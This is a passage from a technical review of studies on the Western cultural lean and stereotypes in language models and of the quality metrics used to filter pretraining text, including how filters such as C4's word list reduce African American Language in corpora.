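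Raw closeness scores can also mislead, because some countries' answers are close to those of all the others. Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether each country's answers were closer to DeepSeek-R1's or to the average across all countries. Chile scored high on closeness to the model but was even closer to the average, so the model under-represents Chilean opinion. The same was true of most countries, but some rich countries were closer to the model.

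### The training text or the questionnaire?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliable the map positions are. They gave the ten questions to 12 models, including Chinese, European and Arabic-oriented ones, in 30 wordings that varied the tone and the description of the respondent. All ten models they could place were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT.

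The positions of single models were much less stable. A change of tone was enough to move Mistral 7B by 2.4 map units, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nguyen and Ahmad express this instability as a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is the spread across wordings, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points between runs and by 2.5 between wordings, while models typically differ from each other by 2 points, the ratio is 1.5. Above 1, the noise is larger than the difference that the researcher wants to interpret. This happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%).

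Refusals also complicated the measurement. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate the acceptability of homosexuality or abortion in any wording. AceGPT, a model with extra training on Arabic text, refused to answer the question about national pride, so it had no valid position on the map. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, AceGPT landed nearest to East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. Three Chinese Qwen models also stayed firmly on the self-expression side. The researchers conclude that the Western clustering reflects the survey, a set of ten questions in English, more than the training data.

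Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from one another. If all the models lean the same way, the denominator is small and the ratio is high, however far the models are from Egypt or Nigeria. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank GPT-4o and Mistral by their positions, but it gives little reason to doubt the lean they share. AceGPT's position depends on an answer the researchers supplied, and they present it only as an illustration. They also asked every question in English, so they could not see how an Arabic-oriented model responds in Arabic.

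Studies that did not use the ten questions also found the lean. Liu and colleagues found it with 144 questions and a different answer format, and Atari and colleagues found it with psychological tasks. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a study that used cultural references in Arabic text instead of a survey and still found a Western default. On balance, the evidence favours a real lean towards Western values, but the survey positions are far less precise than they look.

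The cause of this cultural lean is less certain. Training text is a likely cause, and Zhou and colleagues found the weakest match with WEIRD countries in BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages. But the amount of text does not explain every result. Liu and colleagues were surprised by how closely DeepSeek-R1 matched Slovakia and Mongolia, neither of which dominates the web. Post-training is another possible cause, since developers in different countries may use similar data and norms. None of these studies changed the pretraining text while keeping the post-training fixed, so they cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

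### Asking in another language, or for another country

A model with a Western default can still contain information about other populations. Liu and colleagues switched the prompt to a language of the target country and found closer agreement in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, average agreement across eight models rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, found that translating survey questions, with no other change to the prompt, brought models' answers almost no closer to people's real answers. They put 101 questions to four models for 13 combinations of language and country. They also tried telling the model that the user came from the country, asking it to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows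 how much each prompt reduced the distance to the real survey answers, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. Negative values mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
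| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, it cut the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The distance could not have reached zero, because each model gave one answer and people within a country disagree. If 60% of people in a country say yes and 40% say no, even the best single answer leaves a distance of 0.4.

The two studies may disagree about language because the researchers asked models for different things. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages for all the options, and a request in Chinese may have led models to estimate what Chinese speakers think. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer, which looks more like the model's own opinion. Neither team tested this explanation.

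Other work suggests that changing the language of a prompt changes a model's answers without reliably bringing them closer to the speakers' values. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the prompt's language, but detected no link between these shifts and speakers' values in survey data. The study covered only 16 languages, so it could have missed a link. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in several languages with survey data. The judgements varied by language but did not reproduce the moral differences between countries, and they still agreed most with the data from WEIRD countries.

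The gains from prediction suggest that models have learned something about other countries that their default answers do not reflect. This knowledge is patchy, as Wedgwood and colleagues saw the largest improvements on religion, gender roles and work, and much smaller ones on trust in institutions and democracy. They also warn that naming a country can draw out stereotypes about its people, so a closer match to the average answer does not mean that a model represents them well.

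### Local stereotypes in stories

StereoTales examines the stories models write, rather than measuring opinions as surveys do. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 attributes, such as "high income", and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. This produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, about 650,000 in all. Native speakers translated the prompts to preserve cultural differences that automatic translation can lose.

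Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. Le Jeune and colleagues used a measure called lift to find combinations that were more common than expected. Lift is the same ratio that PMI uses for words, without the logarithm. If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2. Many were harmless, such as children being students. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

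Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and 12 of them linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that ranked higher on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, produced slightly more harmful associations (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models).

About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. They connected rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. Other stereotypes, such as associating women with administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations even though Dutch belongs to a different language family, which suggests that models pick up regional stereotypes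 as well as linguistic ones.

Le Jeune and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of harmful associations models produced in a language and that language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Having little training text in a language could make models do worse, because developers have less material for making them safe, or better, because the models have been trained on fewer stereotypes. Models produced 171 distinct harmful associations in Italian, 157 in Arabic and 150 in English, and the correlation with web share was only 0.18. When the researchers counted an association once for every model that produced it, the correlation was 0.56, but with ten languages this could still be due to chance.

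There are several possible reasons. The two expected effects could cancel out, and a language's share of the web may differ from its share of a given model's training data. The British raters probably also missed some stereotypes that would offend readers of Hindi or Arabic. The stereotypes common to all ten languages suggest that a model may learn an association from text in one language and repeat it in others. Its output in a language with little text would then depend partly on English training text. Whatever the reason, the amount of text in a language is a poor guide to the stereotypes a model will produce in it.

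### Training a model on a country's answers

Developers can also fine-tune a model on survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six small open models, using answers from 20 respondents from each of 14 countries. They then gave each model details about other respondents, such as age group, sex and education, asked it to answer as those people, and measured how closely its answers matched their real ones. The match improved for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

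The fine-tuned models also gave nearly everyone the same answers. Zhang and colleagues scored diversity by how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. The average number of different options chosen per question fell to between 1.1 and 1.7, compared with 3.6 among real people. Answers this uniform also leave out most of the disagreement within each country. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much".

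The researchers suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network. Their scoring method may also encourage the problem, because a model can improve its score by ignoring the minority answer. Suppose 60% of a country's people say yes to a question, and a model can't predict which ones. Answering yes every time matches 60% of people, while answering yes at random 60% of the time matches only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

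Fine-tuning can also move the error from one group to another. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on the five demographic groups it represented worst, all of them American. Its error for those groups fell by 16.8%, but the five groups it represented worst afterwards all consisted of elderly Chinese people.

### When local values conflict with rights

A perfect match with local opinion would not always be desirable. In the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced both sets of answers would be culturally accurate but would sometimes excuse domestic violence.

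Zhou and colleagues looked for this conflict in five models. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each survey answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They agreed with human judgements in 91% of sampled cases. The study found that BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. In one such answer, BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

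That comparison holds only against GPT-4, which had a violation rate of 11.9%, compared with 14.0% for Qwen and 15.6% for BLOOM. GPT-3.5 matched WEIRD countries about as closely as GPT-4, but its rate was 13.9%, almost the same as Qwen's. Llama 3 was also more WEIRD than Qwen and had a higher rate, 14.7%. GPT-4 may simply have had more effective safety training. The method is also flawed, because GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged their own answers, and because the judges counted it as a violation to say that a country's opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, even though that answer reports an abuse without approving of it.

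The pattern also changes with the choice of rights document. Under the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 had the highest violation rate (16.7%), while Qwen (13.7%) and BLOOM (14.2%) were close to GPT-4 (13.5%). The study gives only weak evidence that making a model less Western makes it more likely to violate human rights. The conflict remains in principle, because nothing in the method of training a model to match majority opinion excludes the majority's prejudices. Rejecting them requires a separate standard, which need not be Western, since charters from Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa also affirm equality and dignity.

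## Metrics that score training text for quality

Models learn stereotypes and cultural assumptions from their training text, so choosing better text seems like an obvious remedy. Developers already discard most of the web pages they collect, but they seldom choose pages by how they portray people. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) finds no agreed definition of data quality and notes that most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) reserves "high-quality" for text that people wrote and probably edited, such as books, Wikipedia and journal articles.

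In practice, a developer's metric defines what counts as quality. Albalak and colleagues divide every selection method into a function that scores each document and a procedure that uses the score to decide whether to keep it. The same scores can produce very different datasets, depending on whether a developer keeps only the highest-scoring documents or samples at random with better odds for higher scores.

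### Rules about form

The simplest metrics count surface features of a page and compare them with fixed limits to decide whether to keep it. The rules for MassiveText, the corpus used to train DeepMind's model Gopher, exclude any document with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with more than one symbol such as "#" for every ten words. They also exclude a document if a repeated line makes up over 30% of it.

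Developers used to set such limits mostly by looking at samples. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, set them more systematically for FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face. They calculated over 50 statistics for two versions of the same web crawl, one of which had produced better models, and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. This gave them 16 candidate rules. They tested each by training small models, and kept three, which drop a page if:

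- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines; or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. They work well for filtering out menus and keyword lists, but they don't measure meaning. A poem with short, unpunctuated lines breaks two of them. Some developers also drop every page that contains a word from a list of obscene terms, which can remove legal and medical text.

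### Removing duplicates

Deduplication compares documents with one another. To find exact copies, developers compute a short code, called a hash, for each piece of text. Identical pieces have the same hash. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) found in *CCNet* that duplicated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot of the web.

Near-copies need a measure of similarity. Penedo and colleagues break each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents, *s*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Nobody can calculate this for every pair of pages on the web, so they use a shortcut called MinHash. They apply 112 different hash functions to the runs and keep only the smallest result from each. Two documents have the same smallest result for any one function with probability *s*. The researchers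 sort the 112 results into 14 groups of eight, and count two documents as duplicates if all eight results match in at least one group:

P(duplicate) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This probability is about 77% for documents with a similarity of 0.75 and 5% for those with a similarity of 0.5. The researchers keep one document at random from each cluster of duplicates.

A document can be rare and still be of poor quality. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest, which eliminated up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, which they had deduplicated separately. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving pages contained more adverts, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text. The team therefore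 chose to remove duplicates only within each snapshot.

### Likeness to Wikipedia

Wenzek and colleagues wanted a score that would work in many languages. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple language model on Wikipedia that predicts each token from the four before it. They then measured how well it predicted the text of web pages, using a quantity called perplexity:

PPL = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | the preceding tokens) ]

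N is the number of tokens and wᵢ is the token at position i. The expression in brackets is the average penalty that pretraining minimises. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the page more closely resembles Wikipedia.

The team divided the pages in each language by perplexity into three equal parts, called the head, middle and tail. Journalism and other well-written text ended up in the head, while pages full of keywords got high perplexities. The tail also contained valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as conversational blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. The team therefore deleted nothing based on the score. Other developers were less cautious, and the multilingual corpus CC-100 contains only pages with low perplexity.

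Perplexities aren't comparable between languages. The English model was trained on 534 million units of text and the Gujarati model on only 12 million, so a high perplexity in Gujarati may reflect a weak model more than a poor page. Wenzek and colleagues therefore set separate perplexity limits for each language.

### Classifiers trained on reference text

A perplexity filter needs only examples of good text. A reference classifier also needs examples of ordinary text, and learns to tell them apart. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, two collections of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with enough votes. The ordinary examples came from the unfiltered web. The score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a page belongs with the good examples. In a simple classifier, it is:

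score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is a constant plus the average weight of the page's words and word pairs. Training raises the weights of those that are more common in the reference text. Since no reference collection covers every kind of good writing, OpenAI added some randomness to the selection to let a few low-scoring pages through.

The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called DCLM, works in the same way but uses quite different reference text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's good examples are instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset for training assistants, and questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with their most upvoted answers. DCLM keeps the 10% of pages with the highest scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025)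 examines some of the classifier's unexpected scores and suggests that it may have learned to give news articles low scores simply because they aren't questions and answers.

Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR) replaces the classifier with two simple language models, one trained on the reference text and one on the general collection. It scores a document by log P(document | reference) − log P(document | general). Subtracting the second term prevents a document from scoring well just because it consists of common phrases.

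### One fact in two styles

Suppose a developer has to rank two passages about bread. The first is encyclopedic:

> Yeast ferments the sugar in dough and produces carbon dioxide, which causes the bread to rise.

The second is conversational:

> So the yeast eats the sugar and burps out gas, right? The gas gets stuck, and that's why your bread puffs up.

This example uses illustrative probabilities for four words from each passage, ignoring punctuation. A model trained on Wikipedia might give the words "produces carbon dioxide which" probabilities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 1/10,000, so the typical probability per word is the fourth root of that, 1/10, and the perplexity is 10. For "burps out gas right", the probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. Their product is 1/100,000,000, so the perplexity is 100. The conversational passage scores worse mainly because the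 word "burps" is rare in Wikipedia.

A classifier's ranking depends on the reference text it uses as good examples. When the reference text is encyclopedias and books, the classifier gives positive weights to words such as "ferments" and "produces" and a negative weight to "right?". When "Explain Like I'm Five" is a reference, phrases such as "that's why your" are typical of the good examples.

| Passage | Perplexity under Wikipedia model (lower is better) | Classifier: books and encyclopedias | Classifier: questions and answers |
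|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 10 | 0.88 (z = 2) | 0.50 (z = 0) |
| Conversational | 100 | 0.27 (z = −1) | 0.73 (z = 1) |

The two classifiers rank the passages in opposite order, although both passages explain the same fact correctly. Accuracy has little effect on any of these scores. Replacing "yeast" with "salt" in the encyclopedic passage would make it false, but most of its word sequences would stay the same and its scores would barely change. For the same reason, a demeaning description of an ethnic group could score well if it were written in the style of an old encyclopedia.

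### Ratings by a language model

A large language model can judge qualities of a text beyond its vocabulary. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the better writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which needed more expertise to understand. They collected judgements on 250,000 pairs for each question and presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

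To turn these choices into ratings, they used the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the ratings of the two texts. If B's rating is one point higher, B should win 73% of comparisons. Developers train reward models on human preferences with the same formula. Wettig and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings and applied it to a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

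The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of documents because it was better at this than at giving marks. When it ranked ten documents by writing style, its agreement with their own ranking was 0.79 using pairs and 0.61 using marks out of ten, where 1 means an identical order. It still gave some pages high ratings for educational value when they were about schools and universities but taught nothing.

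FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected by scoring pages for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and told it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. A small model learned to imitate the scores and rated all of FineWeb, and the team kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. On pages held back for testing, the small model identified which pages to keep with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 82%, judged against Llama's scores rather than teachers'. Developers still use the dataset, for example in *EngGPT2* (2026).

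A more direct method, AskLLM, prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be useful for training another language model, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

### Variety across a dataset

A thousand excellent articles about the same football match would make a poor training set. Diversity measures therefore score a whole dataset. Some of them, such as MTLD, measure how varied the vocabulary is. The Vendi score starts from the similarity of every pair of documents and estimates how many truly different documents there are:

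Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of documents. Four completely different documents score 4, while two pairs of identical documents score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common.

Selecting training text only by quality reduces its diversity. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several quality metrics to select the top-scoring text from a large web corpus, in amounts from 100 billion to 900 billion tokens. They then trained a model on 100 billion tokens from each selection. The model trained on only the highest-scoring text performed worst. That text was also the least varied in content, which the researchers think explains the result.

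The researchers started with 11 quality scores for each document, including coherence, depth and factual accuracy. Many of these scores are correlated, so adding them up counts the same thing several times. The researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into uncorrelated scores, then selected the top documents on each of the first four. A model trained on this selection averaged about 66% on five benchmarks, compared with 63% for a model trained on a random selection.

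These metrics measure the variety of words and subjects. A dataset that covers a wide range of subjects could score well even if nearly all its authors came from one country.

### Estimating a document's effect on test results

Influence and utility scores try to predict how much a document will improve a model on a chosen test. A datamodel does this by experiment. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data and record each one's test result. They then fit a formula that predicts the result from the subset, which in its simplest form is:

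predicted result = b + the sum of wᵢ over all documents i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is the score of document i, and it is positive if models do slightly better when their training data includes that document. Albalak and colleagues report that datamodels selected better data than DSIR when researchers kept less than a quarter of the collection, but needed far more computing power.

Other methods, such as LESS, avoid most of the retraining. They calculate how training on an example would change the model's parameters, and compare this with the change that would improve the model's answers on the target task. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the example's score.

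### Checking a metric by training on its selections

Researchers usually test a metric by training otherwise identical models on the text it selects and comparing their benchmark scores. For each version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They trained over 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. They chose benchmarks on which scores were similar for different samples of the same data, rose steadily during training, and were above chance for such small models. These criteria are statistically sensible but don't ensure that the benchmarks reflect what users need.

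By this standard, FineWeb-Edu succeeded. It raised scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. These gains are less surprising given that the metric rewards school-level teaching material. The team also used benchmarks to choose the cut-off of 3 points, as a compromise between these exams and tests such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

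Wettig and colleagues compared several metrics by selecting 30 billion tokens with each. The table shows the average score of the resulting models on ten tasks.

| How the researchers selected the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 41.7 |
| DSIR, with Wikipedia as reference | 42.9 |
| At random | 44.9 |
| Rating for writing style | 45.0 |
| Rating for educational value | 46.7 |
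| At random, with 50% more text | 46.8 |

Selecting documents by perplexity or likeness to Wikipedia did worse than using no metric. The perplexities came from a general language model instead of one trained on Wikipedia, and such a model also gives low perplexity to simple, repetitive text. Selecting for good writing style hardly helped. For the two ratings in the table, the researchers sampled documents with probability proportional to e^(s/2), where s is the rating in standard deviations, so a document rated one standard deviation above another was about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. When they took only the top documents for writing style, the average fell to 43.4.

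A dataset's ranking also depends on the benchmarks used and the datasets it is compared with. FineWeb-Edu beat every other open dataset that Penedo and colleagues tried, but Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, found that a model trained on it averaged 36.5 on 18 benchmarks, while a model trained on DCLM's data averaged 42.4. Mi and colleagues had AI systems design instructions for cleaning text, and a model trained on the resulting dataset averaged 44.1. Testing each set of instructions by training a model would have taken thousands of hours of computing, so during the search they had a language model rate samples of the cleaned text out of ten. They then trained models to confirm that higher ratings meant higher benchmark scores.

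### Do the scores predict results?

Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tested whether metrics can predict which dataset will produce the best model. They studied datasets for fine-tuning, not pretraining, so their results may not fully apply to web text. For each of six subject areas, they collected between 8 and 14 public datasets, some on the subject and some not. They fine-tuned three base models on every dataset, tested the resulting models on benchmarks for the subject, and correlated the benchmark results with the datasets' scores on 18 metrics.

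One of the 18 was their own Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), which measures how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset for the subject. It represents 5,000 examples from each as points in space, so that similar texts are close together, and calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two

DAS is −MMD, so it is highest, at zero, when the two sets of points have the same distribution.

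The table gives the absolute value of the average correlation across the three models. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Metric | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| QuRating, expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| QuRating, educational value | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
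| FineWeb-Edu score | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Vocabulary variety (MTLD) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

No metric worked everywhere. Educational value, the best of the QuRating criteria for selecting pretraining text, was nearly useless here. Liang and colleagues also found that the relationship between existing metrics and results sometimes reversed between subjects or models, so a developer who chose the datasets with better scores could unknowingly get worse results.

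Some of these reversals are visible in the averages. In law, the correlations for QuRating's expertise score had magnitudes of 0.72, 0.37 and 0.37 for the three models. If they all had the same sign, they would average 0.49, but the average is 0.24, so one must have the opposite sign. DAS has the same problem in finance, where correlations with magnitudes of 0.18, 0.57 and 0.14 average only 0.18.

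The strong results also call for some caution. With eight datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The study calculated 324 correlations (18 metrics, six subjects and three models), so about 16 would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if no metric worked. Only one of the eight datasets was medical, so it alone could account for much of DAS's success in medicine.

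Another experiment in the study shows why researchers insist on training a model on data before calling the data good. Liang and colleagues had 12 systems, most of them using leading language models, turn ordinary web text into questions and answers. They added each system's set to a general fine-tuning dataset for Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 67.1% on a test of general knowledge without the additions and between 47.4% and 52.9% with them.

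### Why none of these scores measures fairness

Except for rules, deduplication and diversity measures, these metrics define quality as similarity to text that somebody chose, a language model's rating, or how much the text helps a model on a test. Researchers judge nearly all of the metrics, including the rules, by benchmark results. Penedo, Wettig, He, Mi and their colleagues compared datasets using benchmarks that do not measure social bias. Penedo and colleagues checked FineWeb for bias in a separate analysis of word associations. Wu lists bias and low quality as different defects of training data, and Wettig and colleagues warn that their ratings do not measure a text's social value.

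Influence scores could be an exception, because the developer chooses the target and could look for documents that improve results on a bias test such as BBQ instead of an exam. The score would then have the same limits as that test, which draws on American stereotypes and contains few covert cues.

Adding a question about fairness to the other metrics would solve only part of the problem. A language model could give a low score to a page that insults women, but many stereotypes come from the proportions of a whole corpus rather than from any single page. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 profiles of engineers, 850 of them about men. Every profile may be accurate, respectful and educational, and deserve full marks. A filter that keeps them all leaves the share of men at 85%. A stricter filter may raise or lower that share, depending on which profiles happen to resemble the reference text,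 even though nobody has decided what the share should be.

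## Which groups a dataset contains and which ones quality filters remove

A quality filter can change whose writing a corpus contains, even if nobody intends it to. Researchers check for this by comparing how much text a filter keeps from different dialects, neighbourhoods, occupations and world regions, and they have usually found differences. Some are large, but others are hard to interpret because the researchers had no reliable way to tell who wrote a page.

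### Measures of representation

The simplest measure is a group's share of the documents in a corpus. This could mean documents that mention the group, were written by its members, or are in its language or dialect, and these shares can differ widely. For example, an encyclopedia written by men could have as many articles about women as about men.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines two measures based on mentions. The first, demographic representation, counts the words that refer to each group, such as "he" and "she". It then compares the groups' shares with a reference distribution, using the total variation distance:

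TVD = ½ × Σ |observed share − reference share|

where the sum covers all the groups. The second measure, the stereotypical association score, applies the same formula only to words that appear near a particular term, such as "mathematician". If 80% of the gendered words near it are male and the reference is an even split, the score is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.30. A score of 0 means a perfect match. With an even reference, the score can't exceed 0.5 for two groups or 0.67 for three.

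A corpus can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose it mentions men and women equally often overall, but 80% of the gendered words near "mathematician" are male and 80% of those near "nurse" are female. Its demographic representation score is 0, but its stereotypical association score is 0.30 for both jobs. The scores don't show which group is over-represented, and they depend on the reference used. Compared with a workforce that is 70% male, "mathematician" would score only 0.10. Researchers devised these measures for model-generated text, but the software package *FairLangProc* (2025) calculates them for any set of sentences and any reference, so developers can also apply them to training data.

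*Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes two other measures. The representation rate compares the size of the smaller group with that of the larger one. If the required rate is 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 people needs at least 445 women, because 445/555 is about 0.8. Data coverage only requires enough examples of each group, whatever its share. The survey describes the representation rate as a stronger safeguard, but harder to achieve. A very large corpus can satisfy coverage and still have a very low representation rate. In the open corpus Dolma, a classifier found about 3.1 million documents in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. That might be enough for coverage, but it is only 0.12% of the documents.

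### African American Language in 12 corpora

This figure comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which searched for AAL in 12 open, mostly English corpora, using samples of the four largest. The paper used a classifier developed on Twitter posts that estimates which demographic group's English a text most resembles, and counted a document as AAL if that was the most likely label. The table shows some of the results.

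| Corpus | Documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4, before removing pages with blocked words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has had little filtering, though its figure is a rough estimate that could be off by half. FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, has the lowest share, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline because they did not expect it to contain much everyday language.

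The two versions of C4 show most clearly what a single filter removes, because they differ only in whether the developers removed pages containing a word from a list of obscene terms. The counts imply that this filter removed about 37% of the documents classified as AAL, but only about 8% of all documents. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common AAL feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Use of such features varies with region and class, so the filter may affect some AAL speakers more than others.

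However, the classifier is often wrong. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts from C4. When the classifier gave a text a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, the judges found features of AAL in 44.7% of cases. When the probability was above 90%, they found such features in only 23.0%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The true shares could therefore be well below those in the table, but they could also be higher, since the researchers did not measure how much AAL the classifier missed.

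Even texts that do contain features of African American Language (AAL) may not represent its speakers well. The judges thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents classified as AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech.

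The judges also considered 28.9% of the AAL texts in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and said that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, but they barely agreed on which texts these were. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.75 on whether a text contained features of AAL, but 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes. The 24.5% figure therefore reflects how often a judge saw a stereotype, and is little help in deciding which texts to remove.

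### Do filters prefer mainstream English?

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality. They ran each filter on equal numbers of texts in African American Language (AAL) and in the English associated with white Americans, all from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

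This result depends on the same unreliable classifier, which the researchers used to choose texts with at least an 80% probability of belonging to each variety. If it made as many mistakes on RedPajama-v2 as on C4, most of the supposed AAL texts contained no AAL. In that case, the filters may have been correctly rejecting keyword lists.

A second test used better-documented sources of AAL, including transcribed conversations, but had no mainstream texts for comparison. In this test, 11 of the 16 filters favored the conversations over hip hop lyrics and tweets. Since such transcripts are rare online, Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The evidence about C4's word list is somewhat stronger, because a separate tool for detecting grammatical features found every feature of AAL less often after filtering.

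### How unequal retention changes a group's share

Suppose a group wrote a share *p* of the pages, and a filter keeps a fraction *a* of its pages and a fraction *b* of everyone else's. The group's new share is:

new share = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

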